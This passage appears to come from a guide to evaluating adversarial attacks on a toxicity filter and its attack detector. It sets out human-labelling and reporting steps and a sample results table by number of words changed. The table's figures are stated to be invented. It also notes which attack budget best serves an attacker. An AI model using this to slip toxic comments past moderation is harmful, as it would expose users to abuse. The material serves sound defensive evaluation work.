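6. Ask readers to label a sample from every budget, mixed with unedited comments and without the originals beside them. Sample caught and missed attacks separately, because missed attacks may more often have lost their original label, as they had in the tests of ADDMU.

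7. Report each budget on its own line, with the number of texts behind every percentage.

The results for the 200-word comments might look like this (the numbers are invented, and readers have checked every missed attack):

| Words changed | Comments attacked | Flipped | Flipped and caught | Flipped and missed | Missed and still toxic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 40 | 24 (60%) | 16 | 12 (3% of 400) |
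| 5 | 400 | 160 | 112 (70%) | 48 | 40 (10% of 400) |
| 20 | 400 | 320 | 272 (85%) | 48 | 32 (8% of 400) |

The detector catches a larger share of the heavy attacks, but more toxic comments get through with 20 changes than with one because the filter fails far more often. Five changes work best for the attacker here, though the gap between 40 and 32 comments is small enough to be chance. The detection rate for one-word attacks is also uncertain because it comes from only 40 flipped comments. The true rate could plausibly be from 45% to 74%, while the rate for 20-word attacks is probably between 81% and 88%.
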